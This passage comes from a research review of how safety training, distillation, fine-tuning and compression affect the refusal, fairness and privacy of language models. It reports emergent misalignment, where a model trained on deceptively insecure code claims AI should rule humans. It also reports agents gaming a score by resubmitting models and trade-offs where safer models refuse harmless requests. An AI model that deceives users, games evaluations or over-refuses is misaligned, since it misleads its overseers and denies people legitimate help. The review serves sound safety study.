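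Toxicity barely changed because one stage of training raised it and a later stage lowered it. An automatic measure rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones, so models that imitated the preferred answers learned some toxicity. Training them to favour the preferred answers over the rejected ones then reduced it.

One objection is that nobody wrote this data to teach fairness or privacy. Some of it concerns safety, but it doesn't systematically cover stereotypes or confidential information. The results therefore give reason to doubt that these behaviours will improve without data aimed at them, but they are not evidence that a developer who includes such data will fail.

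The models are also small and old. Li and colleagues expected larger ones to behave similarly because earlier research had not found larger models more trustworthy in these respects, but that is weak evidence for predicting the effects of current training.

Newer studies support parts of the result. In the experiment by Barnhart and colleagues, training on the same Anthropic data left covert racial bias largely in place. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, found something close to the agreement effect when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The chat models leaked fewer personal details than the base models when the prompt included examples of an assistant protecting them, but were more likely to disclose them when the examples showed an assistant doing so. Training had made the models better at following the examples, which could help or harm privacy.

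### Scores across 121 models

Deniz and colleagues offer much broader and more recent evidence. They ran the 46 tests in aiXamine on 121 models and calculated the correlations between the nine service scores.

Scores for related abilities were closely linked. Models that were better at avoiding invented facts also tended to write more secure code, with a correlation of 0.73. Models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39 between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. Safety alignment had a correlation of −0.22 with answering harmless requests, a weak trade-off but a clearer one than the near-zero correlation Al Hasan and Biswas found with 21 models.

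Privacy was the most independent score. Its correlations with the other eight had an average size of 0.13, and six of them were too small to distinguish from chance. The largest, at 0.38, was with safety alignment, and without it the average falls to about 0.09. Deniz and colleagues conclude that standard alignment does not address privacy, but of the eight scores, safety alignment is the one for which the evidence of privacy's independence is weakest.

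Some of that link probably comes from overlap between the tests. The privacy score averages four tests, and one of them rewards a model for refusing to reveal items such as bank details, which is close to what the safety tests reward.

The paper gives all nine scores for 42 of the models, so fairness can be checked too. Across these models, fairness correlates at about 0.1 with safety alignment and almost exactly zero with privacy. Privacy and safety alignment correlate at 0.44, but this drops to about 0.17 without the five largest Qwen3.5 models, which score low on both.

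#### What the correlations can show

Based on these figures, a model's safety alignment score predicts very little about its fairness and not much about its privacy, so a hospital buying a model needs all three scores.

Correlations between models' scores are much less useful for predicting what training will do. Suppose a careful developer's model scores 92 on safety and 90 on privacy, and a less careful developer's scores 82 and 60. Both add refusal training, which raises safety by 3 points and lowers privacy by 5. The first model now scores 95 and 85, and the second 85 and 55. Across the four versions, the correlation between safety and privacy is 0.9 because the more careful developer's models score higher on both, even though the training reduced privacy each time.

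The correlation may also be close to zero even though the training has large effects, for example if a method improves privacy in half of the models and damages it in the other half. Finding out what training does requires comparing each model before and after training.

#### A large fall in privacy

Comparing successive generations of one developer's models comes a little closer to this. Deniz and colleagues made seven such comparisons, and the privacy score fell by at least two points in five of them. The largest fall was 21.7 points, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while the overall score rose by 3.8. According to the paper's appendix, "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, so the newer model is also a smaller version of its generation.

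The published results for each test show where the loss arose. Higher scores mean better privacy.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests for personal details | 98.8 | 97.5 |
| Agreeing with people about what is private | 82.7 | 81.4 |
| Not giving the email addresses of Enron staff | 96.3 | 10.0 |
| Not reproducing personal details from court cases | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Average | 91.1 | 69.4 |

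Nearly all of the fall comes from the Enron addresses. GPT-5 mini did about as well as GPT-4o at refusing requests and judging what is private, and slightly better on the court cases. The result is still worrying, but it comes from one well-known public collection of emails. A more capable model could also guess the Enron addresses that follow an obvious pattern.

The same test shows how much a privacy score can depend on the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 91.5 when asked for the addresses directly, but 2.0 when the prompt included five examples.

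Grok improved slightly in both privacy and overall score from one generation to the next. Deniz and colleagues conclude from this that more capable models need not have worse privacy, and they suggest that choices about training and data explain the losses. These comparisons can't show which choices are responsible, because developers change many things between generations.

### Distillation

DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into Llama 3.1 8B as well as the 70-billion-weight Llama model discussed earlier. Because the distilled model started from known weights, comparing it with the original is a better test of what a single change does. The table gives Deniz and colleagues' scores for Llama 3.1 8B before and after distillation.

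| Service | Llama 3.1 8B | After R1 distillation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers despite small changes in wording | 56.9 | 2.6 | −54.3 |
| Correct answers despite unusual styles | 79.4 | 10.0 | −69.4 |
| Safety alignment | 96.6 | 73.4 | −23.2 |
| Fairness | 65.7 | 59.3 | −6.4 |
| Privacy | 78.6 | 73.5 | −5.1 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 | −1.1 |

Safety alignment, fairness and privacy all deteriorated, but safety alignment fell about four times as far as the other two. This looks like general damage that affected refusal most. It fits the earlier finding that distillation often weakens a model's resistance to attacks.

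Deniz and colleagues call the fall from 56.9 to 2.6 a "robustness collapse". They explain that the student model learned only from its teacher's text and never received corrections to its own. Training therefore made it extremely confident in particular sequences of words, so a slight change in the question could completely change the answer. In support, they found that the distilled model's activations on 50 test prompts had little in common with the original's. The activations of a model distilled with a method that does correct the student's own text resembled the original's much more closely.

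The score of 2.6 may have more to do with the form of the model's answers than with their sensitivity to wording. The test asks models to choose between two or three labels, so guessing would score at least 33, and a model that scores 2.6 is probably failing to give usable answers. It may, for example, reason at such length that it reaches the 2,048-token limit before choosing a label. Distillation from R1 doesn't always cause the collapse, since another R1 distillation, based on Qwen3 8B, scored 65.6 on the same test.

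### Narrow training with broad effects

The evidence so far suggests that the behaviours are fairly independent. However, research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, suggests that they are linked.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The examples contained no opinions about people or society. Yet on a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as claiming that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers.

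In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the same kind of code did not have this effect. So the model in the original experiment seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that would deceive its users, as well as how to write the code. The sample conversations that Askell and colleagues used in 2021 seem to have had a similar but benign effect.

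The best argument for treating alignment as one thing is that a model may have a general representation of what sort of assistant it is, and training that changes this representation could change many behaviours at once. But the behaviours changed unevenly even in this experiment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model trained directly to comply with them, so a refusal test alone would have missed most of the problem. The experiment also didn't measure equal treatment or memorised data, and there is no obvious reason why an assistant's character would affect how many email addresses it has memorised.

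### Ten problems and 1,601 methods

A developer who wants all the behaviours to improve can train for each of them and check that none gets worse, instead of relying on improvement in one to carry over to another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested both parts of this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, with AI agents doing the research.

The researchers chose ten problems, including complying with jailbreaks, social bias, privacy violation, deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training method and applied it to a model with two to seven billion weights, using one graphics processor for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the result. The agents could not train on test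 questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1. Each problem had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed half of the gap on one test and none on another scored zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one test.

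#### Results for each problem

The best-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The unseen test for social bias was a story about two people in occupations that the other tests did not include, and the one for privacy was a set of cases under European data protection law. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

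Some behaviours improved much more than others. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 10, the harm score for following instructions hidden in a document fell from 8.7 to 2.1 in simulated conversations, while the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7. The best method against sycophancy closed 26.4% of the gap.

The agents used familiar methods. Of the 1,601 they proposed, 56% relied on supervised fine-tuning and 28% on preference optimisation, and 63% also included a way to keep the model's abilities close to the original. This supports the view that one set of methods can address many behaviours. But the agents settled on different methods for different problems. Preference optimisation was used in 95% of methods against power-seeking, while 98% of those against sycophancy trained the model on the answers it gave to the same questions when the user applied no pressure.

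The data also had to fit the problem. More than half of the methods used matched pairs, such as the same scenario with and without pressure from a user. These pairs resemble the matched sets that fairness training needs. "Privacy violation" here means revealing or using information in the wrong setting. The agents didn't try to remove memorised data, so their success is not evidence about that part of privacy.

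The methods for all ten problems reduced the ability to follow precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the problems, including jailbreaks and privacy. The method against social bias also reduced accuracy on school maths by five points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged ability, but their test sets were so small that a fall of about 11 points could still pass. This is another instance of the safety tax, which here applied to privacy and fairness as well as refusal.

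The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the problems. The comparison gives the agents an advantage, since each researcher had one attempt and the agents' result is the best of about 150. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the methods that involved cheating became a reported result.

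#### Limited transfer

Another experiment suggests that improvement on one test carries over little to others. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on the problem of hidden instructions using a single test. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but 2.0% on a second test of the same problem and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. When they repeated the experiment with three jailbreak tests, the best methods again barely improved results on the other tests, on average.

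If training against one jailbreak test does not reliably help with another, a developer has little reason to expect it to help with privacy or bias. The main experiment tested each method only on the problem it targeted and on general ability, so a method could have worsened the other nine problems undetected.

#### Improving ten behaviours at once

Chen and colleagues addressed this in two week-long runs on larger models, each with 12 agents. A language model read simulated conversations and rated ten kinds of harm, including help with dangerous acts, hate, self-harm, deception and sycophancy. The researchers rejected any version of a model that was significantly worse on even one of the ten, or that refused harmless requests more often than the original.

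| Result | GLM-4 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Versions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Versions that improved on all ten harms | 116 | 141 |
| Versions rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Average harm, original model (1 to 10) | 6.20 | 6.54 |
| Average harm, best accepted version | 4.92 | 4.30 |

Many versions improved on everything at once. Only two versions in the first run, and none in the second, were significantly worse on any of the ten harms. The main conflict was between safety and usefulness. For GLM-4, the best accepted version closed 9.4% of the gap on help with dangerous acts. A rejected version closed 43.2%, but it refused more harmless requests.

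This is good evidence that one process can reduce several harms together. However, a judge can recognise each of the ten harms by reading one conversation. The ten did not include social bias or privacy violation.

In a third run, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could write training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 sets of data in about 60 hours, and the researchers again rejected any set that significantly worsened one of ten problems. The best set had about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

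The result is remarkably close to that of a company's full training, given how little data was used, but the paper is unclear about what the 65% covers. Its main text refers to the ten problems studied earlier, which include bias and privacy, but the appendix it cites for the audit lists the ten harms from the week-long runs, which include neither. If the audit used the appendix's list, nobody has yet shown that refusal, fairness and privacy can improve together in this way. The score also comes from the same kind of audit on which the agent was trying to improve results, which may make the agent look better than it should in comparison with the released model.

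### What survives fine-tuning and compression

A developer may improve every behaviour before release, but customers often change the model afterwards, such as by fine-tuning it for a task or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware.

Asante and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on maths and programming. After the maths training, the chat version with 13 billion weights refused 36% of attempts to extract email addresses from its training data, down from 58%. It gave the exact address in 0.30% of attempts, up from none. That rate is low, but the maths training contained no email addresses, so the model must already have memorised the ones it gave. The maths training weakened the refusals that had kept it from revealing them.

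Moral judgement was more fragile. The researchers told the seven-billion-parameter base model to disregard morality, then asked it whether various wrong acts were wrong. It accepted 10.2% of them before the maths training and 91.8% after.

#### Low-rank compression

Asante and colleagues mainly studied low-rank factorisation, which replaces a large table of weights with two thin ones. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. Two tables of 4,096 by 512 hold about 4.2 million between them. Multiplying them gives an approximation of the original that keeps the strongest patterns in the weights and loses the weakest.

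They compressed the 13-billion-weight base version of Llama 2 with three methods. Compression affected the behaviours differently:

- The models reproduced less of their training data, probably because they had less capacity for exact detail.
- They disclosed more of the personal details that a user had given them earlier in the conversation.
- Their accuracy in judging whether acts were wrong fell, by up to 40% without examples in the prompt.
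- Two of the three methods made predictions of people's income less fair by sex, race or age. The third, BASEL, left fairness almost unchanged.

Two parts of privacy therefore moved in opposite directions. A single privacy score could have stayed the same while one risk replaced the other.

Asante and colleagues attribute the extra disclosures to damage to refusal. If some of the refusal direction lies among the weak patterns that compression removes, the model can no longer fully produce it. Their figures only partly support this. The table shows results for the milder of two levels of compression. In all but the last column, the prompt included examples of an assistant refusing to disclose personal details.

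| Model | Refused | Disclosed | Disclosed, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, uncompressed | 49.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Compressed with BASEL | 8.9% | 21.4% | 42.0% |
| Compressed with FWSVD | 48.3% | 13.3% | 26.3% |
| Compressed with SVD | 49.0% | 23.6% | 47.3% |

With BASEL, refusals fell sharply and disclosures rose, as the explanation predicts. With FWSVD and SVD, the model refused about as often as before but disclosed four to seven times as much, so something other than refusal must have changed. The uncompressed model often gave a reply that neither refused nor disclosed anything, and the compressed versions may have repeated text from the conversation instead. Stronger compression reduced refusals with these two methods too, to 27.4% with FWSVD and 40.8% with SVD, and disclosures rose further, to 25.1% and 29.2%. Damage to refusal therefore probably explains some, but not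 all, of the extra disclosures.

The original was also a base model with no safety training to lose. Compressing a chat model might do more damage to refusal.

### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Retraining a model for safety after every change is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper repairs. Many use task arithmetic, which treats the change in a model's weights during training as something that can be added to another model:

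safety vector = weights after safety training − weights before it

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + λ × safety vector

Here λ controls the strength of the repair. If it is too small, the model remains unsafe, and if it is too large, the model loses what it learned in fine-tuning. The activation steering described earlier also adds a vector, but only while the model runs, whereas this repair changes the weights permanently.

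Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) refine this method in *ENCHTABLE*. They train a separate model of the same design on safety data, in a way meant to keep the safety vector from affecting other abilities. They then scale the vector when adding it, so that it interferes less with the weights that matter for the new task. The repair doesn't require the customer's training data or further training of the customer's model.

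In the clearest test, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 27.3% after fine-tuning on ordinary programming examples. The repair reduced the rate to 5.1% and barely changed the programming score, which went from 0.601 to 0.595. A simpler method, SafeLoRA, reduced the rate to 2.7%, with a slightly lower programming score of 0.586.

SafeLoRA did much worse elsewhere. On a maths model, it left 57.6% of answers unsafe and removed most of the model's mathematical ability, while ENCHTABLE cut unsafe answers from 47.1% to 1.8% without reducing that ability. ENCHTABLE also worked on other model designs, though not equally well. Unsafe answers fell from 32.4% to 5.4% in a programming model based on Qwen 2.5, and from 64.8% to 15.0% in one based on Mistral.

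These results cover only the narrow sense of safety alignment. Wu and colleagues measured answers to harmful requests and performance on programming, maths and medicine. They did not report whether the repaired models refused more harmless requests, treated groups equally or protected personal data. The safety vector comes from training on BeaverTails, which labels one answer at a time, so there is little reason to expect it to restore equal treatment in a case like the hiring example. Adding the vector would also not remove email addresses from the weights.
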